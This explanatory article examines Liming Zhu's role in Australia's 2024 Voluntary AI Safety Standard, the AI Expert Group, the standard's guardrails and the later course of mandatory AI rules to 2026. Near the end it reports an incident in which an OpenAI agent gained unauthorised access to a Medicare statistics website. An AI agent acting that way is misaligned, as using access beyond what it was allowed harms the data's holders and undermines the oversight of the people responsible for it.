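# Liming Zhu, Australia's AI Expert Group and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard

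## Who advised the government, and what part Zhu had

Liming Zhu is a software engineering researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Zhu works on AI engineering, which covers designing, testing and running the whole software system that contains an AI model. According to the CSIRO staff profile *Dr Liming Zhu*, Zhu completed a PhD at UNSW in 2007, held research posts at the research organisation NICTA from 2006 to 2015, then spent ten years directing software and computational systems research at Data61, CSIRO's digital and AI arm. In 2024, the year most relevant here, Zhu ran one of Data61's research programs, and headed Data61 as a whole only in 2025 and 2026. Zhu has also represented Australia on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risk chaired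 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Panel members gave "technical feedback only" on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and did not endorse any particular policy.

In September 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published two documents about AI safety. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard set out ten guardrails that organisations could choose to follow. In a proposals paper, the department sought public views on making a similar set compulsory in high-risk settings. Zhu's documented link is to the Voluntary Standard. The department has since replaced the Voluntary Standard with newer guidance, and the government has dropped the proposed mandatory guardrails, as Information Age reported.

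Both documents use the terms "guardrail", "developer" and "deployer". A guardrail is a requirement on an organisation that develops or deploys AI, such as testing a system or keeping records about it. The department's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) defines a developer as an organisation that designs, develops, tests and provides AI technologies such as models and components, and a deployer as anyone, whether a person or an organisation, who provides a product or service by supplying or using an AI system. If a bank puts another company's chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer and the company that built the chatbot is the developer. A firm that builds and uses its own system is both a developer and a deployer.

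### The interim response of January 2024

Both documents go back to a public consultation that the government held from 1 June to 4 August 2023 on whether Australia had the right arrangements for governing AI. The department counted more than 500 submissions. Almost all the respondents wanted the government to act, but they disagreed about how. Industry groups preferred strengthening existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, perhaps a dedicated AI act like the one the European Union was then finishing. Respondents broadly agreed that companies' voluntary commitments would not be enough for systems that could cause harm.

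The government replied in January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It did not settle the legal question, and it started two lines of work, each led by a separate body.

Companies had complained that they could not find their way through the "plethora" of AI principles, guidelines and frameworks, so the government asked the National AI Centre, then part of CSIRO, to work with industry to combine them into a single voluntary standard. The department would also consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, where harm can be difficult or impossible to reverse, and set up a temporary expert group to help it develop the options. A smaller action covered voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material. The minister's release *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* presents all three actions together.

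The government began by ordering a voluntary standard, although it had just heard that voluntary commitments fall short. It could produce the standard within months, while legislation would take much longer. The government described the standard as immediate action while it was still considering mandatory rules.

### The AI Expert Group

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, announced the AI Expert Group on 14 February 2024. It had already met once, on 2 February, and its term was to end on 30 June.

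The group advised the department. The Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) quotes the group's terms of reference, which give its purpose as advice on "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails" in high-risk settings. Husic's release, *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), describes the task slightly more broadly, as advice on transparency, testing and accountability, including guardrails. Neither description mentions the Voluntary Standard.

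Husic named twelve members:

- Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist
- Aurélie Jacquet, chair of Australia's national AI standards committee
- Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property
- Angus Lang, an intellectual property lawyer
- Simon Lucey, director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning
- Jeannie Paterson, a founding co-director of the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics
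- Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute
- Nicolas Suzor, who studies the governance of digital technologies
- Toby Walsh, an AI researcher with roles at Data61 and UNSW
- Kimberlee Weatherall, a chief investigator at a national research centre on automated decision-making
- Peta Wyeth, a researcher in human-computer interaction
- Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute

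Zhu is not on the list.

Zhu could easily be mistaken for a member of the AI Expert Group. Walsh, like Zhu, is affiliated with both Data61 and UNSW. Fox comes from the same agency, and at the time also held the Australian seat on the International AI Safety Report's panel that later went to Zhu. The names "expert group" and "expert advisory panel" are also easy to confuse, but the two bodies had different jobs, and Zhu joined the panel later. The department's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists Fox as Australia's representative for the first report. A British government notice of the panel's membership still listed the Australian seat as "Awaiting nomination" on 4 July 2025, a year after the AI Expert Group's term was due to end. The department's *International AI safety report 2026* is the first to name Zhu, for the 2026 edition.

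No source found records Zhu or anyone else joining the group later or attending as a guest. The department's notice of the group (2024) gives its dates and fields of expertise (law, ethics and technology) but no further names. Zhu's biographies are better evidence, because people tend to list this sort of appointment. The CSIRO profile lists many committees and expert bodies but not the AI Expert Group. On *Team*, the staff page of the RAIR Centre in Adelaide, Lucey's entry includes the temporary group and Zhu's does not. Zhu could still have attended briefly as a guest, but these omissions make an unannounced membership very unlikely.

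The government planned to follow the temporary group with a permanent advisory body but abandoned the idea. Information Age found that the department had by then spent $188,337 on selecting members and cut 275 applicants to a shortlist of 12.

### How the Voluntary Standard came about

The National AI Centre produced the Voluntary Standard, and for most of the work it was part of CSIRO, as was Data61. CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* dates the Centre's transfer to the department to 1 July 2024. By then a proposal was already with the minister. The department's *Ministerial Submissions from DISR Science and Technology Group* (2024), a list it released under freedom of information law, has an entry for the "Proposed Voluntary AI Safety Standard" on 20 June. The entry is only a title and a date, so it doesn't show how finished the text was. The final document is dated August 2024 on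 its cover, and the department published it on 5 September.

The Centre thanks three groups on its acknowledgements page. It thanks ten partners in its Responsible AI Network for "guidance and input into the consultation process". They include the Australian Institute of Company Directors, the consumer group Choice and the Centre's own Responsible AI at Scale think tank. It also thanks the reviewers who read the draft, including the competition regulator and the eSafety Commissioner. Its warmest thanks go to Data61, the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute for expertise that went into the "creation and development of the standard".

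Zhu was connected to two of these groups, through the job at Data61 and as a member of the think tank. The membership is listed in an OECD.AI biography, *Liming Zhu*, which is undated but describes two books as forthcoming in 2024, placing it at about the right time. CSIRO's *NAIC Think Tanks* describes the think tank as a group of experts from technology, industry, academia and government, chaired by the company director Judy Slatyer. The group's task was to find practical ways for businesses to adopt AI responsibly, and its first meeting was due in September 2023. The think tank therefore predates the order for a standard, so the Centre already had a group of advisers it could consult.

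The acknowledgements do not name Zhu, but they thank organisations almost throughout, so the omission is weaker evidence that Zhu had no part than it would be in a list of individuals. The reviewers' list does include one private individual, Kendra Vant, so the Centre had no strict rule against naming people. But the page names nobody from the three partners that did the most, which means it omits every other Data61 employee as well as Zhu.

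The two lines of work also shared more people than is clear from the official descriptions. Santow and Simpson-Young sat on the AI Expert Group while their institutes were both partners on the Voluntary Standard, and Walsh had a role at Data61. The Human Technology Institute (2024) said it worked in partnership with the Centre, Gradient and Data61, and concentrated on giving the ten guardrails a human-centred basis. There seems to be no equally specific public account of what Data61 did.

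### The evidence for a personal contribution

The most direct claim is in Zhu's CSIRO profile, which lists "Contributions to Australia's voluntary AI safety standard" among selected impact stories. CSIRO also makes a looser claim there, that Zhu's research has informed national AI safety standards and guidance. Contributing could mean drafting the document, commenting on a draft or speaking at a meeting, whereas research can inform a document even if its writers have never met the researcher. The profile gives no clause, date or description of the task for either claim.

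Other biographies repeat the claim. InformIT's *Liming Zhu* and a speaker's note from The Hatchery, an events company, both list contributing to Australia's AI safety standard or standards among Zhu's roles, and the two lists have nearly the same items in nearly the same order. Biographies like these usually start from text that the subject supplies, so they are best treated as one piece of evidence rather than several independent ones. That evidence still has some value, because CSIRO housed the National AI Centre for most of the drafting period, was in a good position to know who took part, and would have been taking a strange risk by publishing an unfounded claim on its own website. Zhu quite likely contributed in some way, but how much is unclear.

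Yue Liu was a research engineer in Data61's Software Engineering for AI team from September 2023 to March 2025. According to Liu's CV, Liu worked with the National AI Centre and led the "mapping" of a responsible AI pattern catalogue (reusable practices for building AI systems responsibly) to a draft of the Voluntary Standard. The CV is the only source found that describes a particular piece of work on the standard by a particular person at Data61. It shows that the team had access to a draft and compared its own practices with it.

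Liu's CV does not show that anything from the catalogue ended up in the standard. The same line of the CV also lists mappings to the EU AI Act, which Data61 did not write, and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A mapping can be used to suggest changes to a draft or to check how well a catalogue covers somebody else's requirements, and Liu does not say which this was. The CV mentions Zhu only as one of three PhD supervisors. Qinghua Lu led the team, and the RAIR Centre also credits Lu with contributing to Australia's AI safety standard, so Zhu is not the only senior person at Data61 who may deserve credit.

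The published text offers little support for the claim about research. Of the 94 notes at the end of the Voluntary Standard, 67 cite ISO/IEC 42001, and most of the others cite government bodies, the World Economic Forum and the American standards institute NIST. None cites a paper or book by Zhu, or anything from Data61. Practical guidance often leaves out the research behind it, so the missing citations don't disprove the claim, but a reader cannot trace any of the ten guardrails back to Zhu's work from the document alone.

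No source found gives Zhu an individual role in the proposals paper, even in general terms. The AI Expert Group gave its advice on this paper. The department's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) credits that advice along with earlier consultations and talks with industry, academia and the community. When the department released the paper, it wrote that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group. In *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024), the Gradient Institute distinguished between its roles in the two documents, saying that its chief executive belonged to the group the department consulted on the paper and that its team had input into the standard.

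Data61's work on the Voluntary Standard could conceivably have influenced the proposed mandatory guardrails indirectly, because the two sets of guardrails are nearly the same. But the department describes the first nine voluntary guardrails as "aligned closely with proposed mandatory guardrails". If that wording reflects the order of events, the standard borrowed mainly from the mandatory proposals, so Data61's work on it is unlikely to have shaped them.

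## How the Voluntary AI Safety Standard works

Each of the ten guardrails in the Voluntary Standard opens with a broad commitment and breaks it into numbered actions, 116 in all. An organisation does some of these, such as writing an AI policy, once for the whole business, and repeats others, such as assessing risks, for every AI system it uses. Fully adopting the standard means following all ten guardrails for as long as the systems are running.

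The National AI Centre wrote this first version mainly for deployers and left the more complex guidance for developers to the next one. During drafting it heard that deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses using AI, needed the most help. Most buy their systems from somebody else, so nine of the ten guardrails end with procurement advice on what to ask a supplier and put in the contract. A bank can follow that advice more easily than a small shop, because a large AI company has little reason to renegotiate its terms for a small customer. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, raised a similar problem with the plan for mandatory guardrails in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments from September 2024. Noetel argued that rules should target whoever can best manage the risk. That usually means the developers of the most advanced models,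 since Australian businesses have little practical control over "black box" systems.

### What an organisation has to produce

Under Guardrail 1, the organisation appoints an overall owner for its use of AI, writes a strategy and policies, plans how it will comply with the relevant laws, and works out what training its staff need. Its leaders remain accountable even when a supplier built the system. The guardrail's title includes the word "publish", but its 21 actions only involve documenting and communicating, mostly within the organisation.

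The risk assessment in guardrail 2 starts from what an organisation learns by consulting people under guardrail 10. The organisation lists the groups that a system may affect, records where people come into contact with the system, and writes an impact assessment if any of those contacts could cause harm. It then decides how much risk it will tolerate, assesses each system against that limit, adds controls and checks whether they worked. It repeats the assessment periodically, and whenever the system or its use changes significantly.

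One of the standard's fictional examples shows how consultation can change a decision. EcoRetail, a chain of 15 shops, considers buying facial recognition to spot shoplifters. The vendor claims 99% accuracy, which means about three wrong identifications a day for 300 daily visitors. EcoRetail drops the plan after staff ask whether the figure holds for everyone and learn that accuracy falls to 95% for particular racial groups, an error rate five times as high.

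Guardrails 3 and 4 cover data and testing. For each system, the organisation records where the data came from, what rights it has to use them, and how it has applied Australia's privacy principles and basic cybersecurity measures. Before testing, it sets acceptance criteria, which are measurable thresholds for deciding that a harm is under control. Each criterion must relate to a harm from the risk assessment and come with a written reason for its threshold. A test plan then covers both the AI model and the whole system, using data not used in training. For systems based on large language models, the plan also includes red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The accountable person reads the test report and decides whether to deploy. Afterwards the organisation monitors the system and either schedules audits or records why the level of risk makes them unnecessary.

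Under guardrail 5, on human control, each system needs a competent person with the authority and tools to intervene. The organisation decides before launch what oversight and monitoring the system needs, and trains its users and operators. None of the guardrail's eight actions specifies a mechanism, such as a stop control or a maximum response time.

Under guardrails 6 and 7, the organisation decides how to tell people that they are dealing with AI or that AI played a part in a decision about them. It labels AI-generated content where people would expect a label. It also sets up a complaints process, puts someone in charge of it and reviews disputed outcomes. A rejected loan applicant could use this process to challenge the decision, but the standard sets no deadline for a reply and gives no automatic right to a human reviewer.

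Under guardrail 8, developers tell deployers what a system can and cannot do, how they tested it and what risks they know about, although they may withhold commercially sensitive details. Deployers report faults, incidents and unexpected bias to developers. The two sides also agree on who monitors the system and who fixes it. Under guardrail 9, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, listing each one's owner, purpose, data, test results, risks and review dates. These records would have prepared it for the conformity assessments that the department was proposing as the tenth mandatory guardrail.

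### How a company rates the risk

The amount of testing and oversight depends on how risky the system is. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists five attributes that can raise the risk, with questions about each. Answering "yes" to a question means a higher level of risk.

| Attribute | What raises the risk | Example in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Technical architecture | The system's workings are opaque, or it uses generative AI that could produce harmful output | Generative AI writes HR marketing material |
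| Purpose | The output has a legal or otherwise significant effect on a person, and any harm would be hard to contest | A bank decides on a home loan |
| Context | The system affects people with extra legal protection, such as children, or operates in a public space | A retailer uses facial recognition |
| Data | The system uses personal or sensitive information, or data that represent people poorly | A small firm's chatbot confirms contact details |
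| Level of automation | The system makes decisions without meaningful human oversight | Autonomous forklifts move pallets |

There is no scoring formula. A company that answers "yes" three times knows that its system is riskier than one with no "yes" answers, but has to decide for itself whether the risk is high. The chatbot in the table gets a "yes" just for handling personal information, so a single "yes" can't by itself show that a system is high-risk.

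Much of the rest of the standard comes from two existing documents. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an organisation to set policies, assign roles, look for failures and correct them. Guardrail 1 often follows it clause by clause. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. The Centre cites it for actions such as finding out what training staff need. A company that works in several countries can therefore reuse much of its paperwork.

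The Department of Industry, Science and Resources overstates this benefit on its web page for the standard, where it assures businesses that if they comply with the standard "they will also comply with international laws". Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework is a law, and the standard contains a warning that organisations may have to comply with other countries' laws as well.

### The warehouse example

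The most detailed example of testing is about ManufaxCo, a fictional manufacturer that has built a system called SafeZone. Its cameras watch for spills, obstructions and people entering unsafe areas, and workers can give it spoken commands. ManufaxCo identifies concerns about reliability, fairness and privacy in its risk assessment and sets acceptance criteria for each. For example, speech recognition must be at least 90% accurate across different accents, and the system must run 99.5% of the time over three months, which allows about 11 hours of downtime.

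Two figures matter most for the hazard detector. Recall, the share of real hazards it catches, must be greater than 0.9. The false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false, must be less than 0.3, because false alarms stop work unnecessarily. If a test contains 100 hazards and the detector catches 92, it passes on recall despite missing eight. It may then raise at most 39 false alarms, which would be 29.8% of its 131 alarms. One more would bring the rate to 30.3%, and the system would fail.

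The limit on false alarms is much harder to meet where hazards are rare. If only two real hazards occur during a pilot and the detector catches both, a single false alarm makes the rate one in three. ManufaxCo tests detection with staged hazards and counts false alarms during ordinary work in a small pilot. Both tests are sensible, but the example doesn't explain how to combine their results into one rate. It also doesn't explain the choice of 0.9 and 0.3, although guardrail 4 calls for a written justification.

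SafeZone fails its first test because it raises too many false alarms during normal work. The developers trace the problem to differences between the training data and the pilot plant, including lighting, camera angles and wall colours. They update the data and test again. Meanwhile, workers report that the speech recognition works poorly with some accents, so ManufaxCo replaces it with another vendor's model. The accountable owners then approve the system. A month later, monitoring reveals a camera calibration fault, which the company fixes before installing SafeZone in more warehouses.

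The number of accidents falls and the system meets all its criteria. Then the warehouses bring in new machinery and materials, creating hazards that were not in the training data. SafeZone fails to recognise them, and several near misses follow. ManufaxCo learns of the problem from incident reports, then updates the training data, retrains the model and tests it again.

The near misses show why guardrail 4 includes a way for people to report problems. Staff can identify false alarms by checking each alarm, but hazards the detector misses don't appear in the alarm log, so a company that relied on the log alone could believe its detector was still working well. Guardrail 2 calls for a new risk assessment after a significant change. The example doesn't mention one, but an assessment when the machinery arrived might have prevented the near misses.

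ManufaxCo is also an odd example for a standard aimed at deployers, because it built the SafeZone detector itself and could retrain it. A company that had bought SafeZone would have had to ask the supplier for a new version or switch the detector off.

### The arguments over a voluntary scheme

The standard creates no new legal duties. Existing law still applies, including consumer, privacy and anti-discrimination law. The standard uses a Canadian case to show that using a chatbot is no defence. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected that argument.

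The department argued that a voluntary standard would clear up the confusion companies had complained of, and that following the guardrails would protect their reputations, help them work across borders and prepare them for future legislation. Husic, the minister, also wanted more people to use AI, and thought they would have to trust it first. The argument about future legislation became much weaker when the government dropped the mandatory guardrails.

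Kok-Leong Ong, a professor of business analytics at RMIT University in Melbourne, doubted that voluntary measures would be effective enough. In RMIT's *Will new AI Safety Standards actually keep us safe?*, Ong warned that companies could apply the safeguards selectively, that the standard was ambiguous because it left businesses to assess their own risk, and that workers lacked the necessary training. But Ong also worried that compulsory rules might only add red tape. Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT, welcomed the standard as an interim measure and wanted mandatory guardrails to protect consumers and employees.

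Ong's point about ambiguity is strong because organisations also choose their own acceptance criteria. ManufaxCo could have accepted a detector that missed a quarter of all hazards if it wrote down a reason, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. A national threshold wouldn't solve this, because no single figure could suit both a hazard detector and a shopping chatbot. The written reasons may still have some value as evidence if an injured worker sues for negligence.

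### How many organisations use it

The best evidence on uptake comes from Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the National AI Centre. In April and early May 2025, the research firm surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy. A third (33%) said their organisation had the Voluntary Standard in place, a respectable figure for a document then about eight months old. But everyone in the sample worked for an organisation with at least 20 employees that was already using or introducing AI, so the share among all Australian businesses is probably much lower. The 33% figure is also self-reported.

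Organisations' practices seem to have changed little since the standard was launched. At the launch, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that organisations had adopted an average of 12 out of 38 responsible AI practices. The 2025 average was about 14 out of 45, based on the averages for Fifth Quadrant's four maturity groups, weighted by size. Both figures are just under a third. They give no sign of a large effect, but they can't show that the standard failed, because the two lists of practices differ and the second survey came soon after the launch.

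Organisations also rated themselves more highly than their practices justified. On human control, 58% were highly confident in their performance, while only 23% had specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. Fifth Quadrant presents this as a gap of 35 percentage points, the widest for any guardrail. This measure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because 37% had some mechanism for human intervention, which is closer to the subject of the confidence question.

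More than two-thirds of the organisations used AI from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's performance claims, the lowest result for any of the 45 practices. This is especially concerning because the standard relies heavily on procurement.

### The Guidance for AI Adoption

The National AI Centre replaced the standard on 21 October 2025. Experienced users of AI had found the ten guardrails useful, but most businesses wanted something simpler. National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) has a short version for small organisations and beginners, and a detailed one for governance and technical staff. It is also voluntary. The ten guardrails became six practices:

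| New practice | Main content from the old guardrails |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Accountability (1), and much of human control (5) |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Complaints (7) and consultation (10) |
| Measure and manage risks | Risk management (2) |
| Share essential information | Informing people (6), sharing information between companies (8) and record keeping (9) |
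| Test and monitor | Data protection (3) and testing (4) |
| Maintain human control | Human oversight from guardrail 1, with new rules on shutting systems down |

The detailed version has 74 numbered actions instead of 116, but many of them contain long lists, so the amount of work has fallen less than the number of actions. The table for converting old actions to new ones contains errors. For example, it places the list of information that developers should give deployers in clause 4.5.2, which doesn't exist. The list is in clause 4.3.2.

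There are now separate actions for developers. These include giving deployers their test results before deployment, setting up a channel for reporting unexpected behaviour, and building in ways for people to intervene. Developers of general-purpose AI should also disclose where their training data came from and test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make biological weapons, with tests that become more demanding as the models become more capable. The Centre added a sixth risk attribute, system design, for tools that people can easily adapt to unintended uses. These additions partly address Noetel's objection, though developers remain free to ignore them.

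Data61's role in the new document is better recorded than its role in the standard. According to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, Data61's Privacy Technology Group led the work on sections 4.2 and 4.4, which cover transparency, explainability and the labelling of AI-generated content. A CSIRO article (2025) describes the guidance as a joint product with the Centre. Zhu appears in the article as Data61's acting director, but only in a photograph about a separate project with the New South Wales auditor-general.

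The one traceable link to Zhu's own research is in the National AI Centre's glossary, where the centre credits its definition of "evaluation" to a 2024 paper by Boming Xia and colleagues, including Zhu. The entry distinguishes between evaluating an AI model and evaluating the whole system around it.

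## The plan for mandatory guardrails and what became of it

The government released its plan for binding rules on the same day as the Voluntary Standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the plan in its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The paper was a consultation document with 16 questions for the public, not a draft law.

The department argued that Australian law mostly deals with harm after it happens, and mostly puts duties on the businesses that use AI rather than those that build it. Mandatory guardrails would apply before harm occurred. Their scope would depend largely on what counted as high risk. They would leave low-risk AI alone, so a company using AI to plan parcel deliveries could carry on as before.

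### What counts as high risk

Where an organisation knows or can foresee how people will use a system, it would consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

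The organisation would also consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. It would judge all of these factors together, without a points system.

The department treats a CV scanner that decides whether someone is suitable for a job as high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against some of them. On human rights, the paper cites a case of software that systematically discriminated against women applying for engineering jobs. It also gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect on a person. If the software marks down older applicants, it harms them as a group too. Physical safety hardly matters here, and the effect on society depends on how many employers use the same product. Severity depends on how many people apply, how likely errors are and what the employer does to catch them. By contrast, software that fills in payroll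 details from attendance records is unlikely to be high-risk.

Software that only ranks applicants is harder to classify, because the employer can say that a person still makes the decision. Suppose 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The software has effectively rejected the other 480, so it should count as high-risk. If the recruiter reads all 500 in the suggested order, it is less clear whether the software is high-risk, and the employer would have to decide.

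The severity test also takes into account how well an organisation has already reduced the risk. An employer that trusted its own bias checks could therefore decide that its software was not high-risk and avoid the guardrails that would have required it to check for bias.

The EU and Canada instead used lists of high-risk uses. Lists are easier to apply but can cover harmless systems, so the EU exempts some, such as AI that performs a narrow procedural task. The department preferred principles, but it asked the public whether a list would be better and whether the government should ban some uses.

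The department proposed treating general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately. Nobody can foresee everything that people will do with these models, so the guardrails would apply to all of them. The department defined a general-purpose model as one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. This broad definition would cover a small language model that a university gives away as well as the most powerful commercial models. The EU has a minimum set of duties for every general-purpose model and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk", which seems a better fit for such a varied group. The department left room for something similar by asking whether some models needed fewer guardrails, and whether to use a technical threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to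 train a model.

Developers of general-purpose models would have to test them for dangerous abilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model that might develop such abilities would also have to tell the government about the training run.

### The tenth guardrail

The first nine mandatory guardrails closely match the first nine voluntary ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail covers consulting the people a system affects, while the tenth mandatory one requires a conformity assessment to demonstrate and certify that a system meets the guardrails. The department still called early consultation critical and expected it to help companies identify risks.

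A company would have to complete the assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market and repeat it periodically. It would also need a new assessment if a deployer retrained the system, or if some other change significantly affected compliance. The assessor would rely on the company's records and accountability documents. A company that passed could publicise its certificate.

At ManufaxCo, the fictional manufacturer, managers approved the warehouse hazard detector themselves. Under the mandatory plan, the company would also have needed a certificate before switching the detector on, assuming that a workplace safety system counts as high-risk. It would probably have needed another after retraining the detector to recognise new machinery. Getting the second certificate might have exposed weaknesses in the new version, but it could also have delayed a fix that workers needed urgently.

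The department left open whether developers could certify their own compliance or would need a third party, a regulator or another government body to do it. It recognised that Australia might not have enough qualified assessors at first. Self-assessment would be quicker, but companies would still be judging their own work, which was one of Ong's objections to the voluntary scheme. The department also accepted that record keeping could be a major burden for small businesses and suggested letting them keep less detailed documents.

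### Three ways to write the law

The department offered three legal options and did not choose between them.

The government could amend existing laws one by one. It might, for example, add guardrails to employment or anti-discrimination law to cover software that ranks job applicants. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and the government could adapt the rules to each field and learn as it went. But some regulators might never make the changes, for lack of money, expertise or interest. Others might define AI differently, leaving a company working in several industries with several sets of rules. Regulators also could not require checks before a product goes on sale unless the law already allowed them, as it does for medical devices.

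A framework law would make the rules more consistent. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, but the definitions would have no force until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would enforce the rules with their existing penalties. But existing laws would keep their limits. If employment law doesn't cover the company that built the ranking software, a shared definition of high risk won't change that. Many agencies would also have to amend their laws at about the same time.

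A single AI Act would have legal force of its own, and an independent regulator would enforce it where existing regulators could not. It could place the same duties on developers across the economy. The main danger is duplication. For example, a company making AI medical devices might have to answer to two regulators. Canada's draft law dealt with this by excluding fields that already had similar rules, and the department suggested doing the same. Finding or creating a regulator would also take time and money.

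The department's analysis favoured doing more than amending laws one by one. The department expected such amendments to leave existing gaps between regulators in place, and thought they might need parts of another option to work properly. Husic, the minister, pushed for standalone legislation, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

### Supporters and opponents

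The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, after four weeks. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, as Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) noted in *Taking responsibility*.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a member of the AI Expert Group, was "really pleased" with the paper. In ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), Weatherall said that Australia had to use AI responsibly to get the most from it.

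AIIA (2024), the technology industry's association, urged the government to adopt the guardrails before the next election. It also called itself "an active participant" in the AI Expert Group, although the minister's announcement lists no AIIA representative among the twelve members. It may have meant that a member had ties to the association, or that it had held talks with the group. A month later, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), AIIA supported clear rules based on risk but asked for enough flexibility to allow innovation.

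Lawyers and payment companies were also broadly positive. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the paper "thoughtfully prepared". AusPayNet's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, from the payments industry, gave general support and welcomed the similarity to other countries' rules. Companies that sell abroad may well prefer one familiar set of rules to several unpredictable ones. But three submissions out of 275 are too few to show how common opposition was.

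The most influential opponent was probably the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In an interim report on data and digital technology in August 2025, it recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had reviewed the gaps in existing law. Even after that review, it wanted them only for harms that neither existing law nor rules covering all technologies could address. The Commission was concerned that AI-specific rules could hold back the economic benefits of AI.

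The Commission's argument works quite well for the ranking software. An employer that rejects women because they are women breaks anti-discrimination law whether or not it uses AI. It works less well for developers, because few Australian laws cover how companies build and test general-purpose models. Rejected applicants may also never learn that software was involved, which would make it very hard for them to use their legal rights.

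### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

When Husic launched the proposals in September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the Voluntary Standard gave businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". By December 2025 Husic was no longer minister, and the government had changed its mind. Its National AI Plan rejected standalone AI legislation in favour of existing laws. The department's *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on safety, leaves existing agencies and regulators responsible for dealing with AI harms in their own fields. This resembles the department's first legal option, but without a common set of guardrails for the regulators to adopt.

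The plan also relied on a new AI Safety Institute, which Ayres and Charlton had announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* the month before. Its job is to monitor and test new AI systems, share what it learns, and advise ministers and regulators. The government promised it $29.9 million. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected it to help hold technology companies accountable, but under the plan it would do so by advising the regulators that enforce the law. The institute became fully operational in early 2026, according to independent member of parliament Kate Chaney's web page *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

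### The return of mandatory rules

The government changed direction again in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Albanese called them "clear, consistent, and mandatory" in a speech reported in Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. He did not want to legislate for every possible risk, which could drive investment away. The standards were to cover much more than safety, including copyright, workplace rights, and the electricity and water that data centres use. SBS called the announcement a shift away from the earlier light-touch approach.

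A few days later, ministers set out a list of safety priorities, which Rowland, Wells and colleagues announced in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Fraser (2026) lists five:

- a digital duty of care covering risks from AI and digital services
- consultation on a second round of privacy reforms
- AI safety at work
- consumer risks, such as surveillance pricing and AI agents that buy things
- a framework for automated decisions by government

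These were plans for later laws and consultations, and the list itself imposed no duties. They are closer to amending laws field by field than to passing a single AI Act.

The plan for frontier AI companies, which the government defines as the developers of the most advanced models, followed a security breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website holding statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government about it three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox, as So (2026) reported in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. The government commissioned a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November and announced six duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to:

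- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- keep up with changes in standards and technology

None of this was law when Albanese announced it. So writes that the government "has established" the regulator but also describes the legislation as pending. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports more clearly that the legislation will create the regulator, which could then impose significant penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the government had set no date for introducing the bill.

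The government is also considering whether to make it a crime for an AI company to fail to take reasonable precautions against its models doing harm. This would be a world first, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. But the review recommended only that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, so accepting its recommendations does not commit the government to creating an offence.

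The new duties overlap with the 2024 guardrails but have a much narrower target:

| | Proposals paper, 2024 | Frontier duties, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including all general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment, perhaps by the developer itself | Independent assessment |
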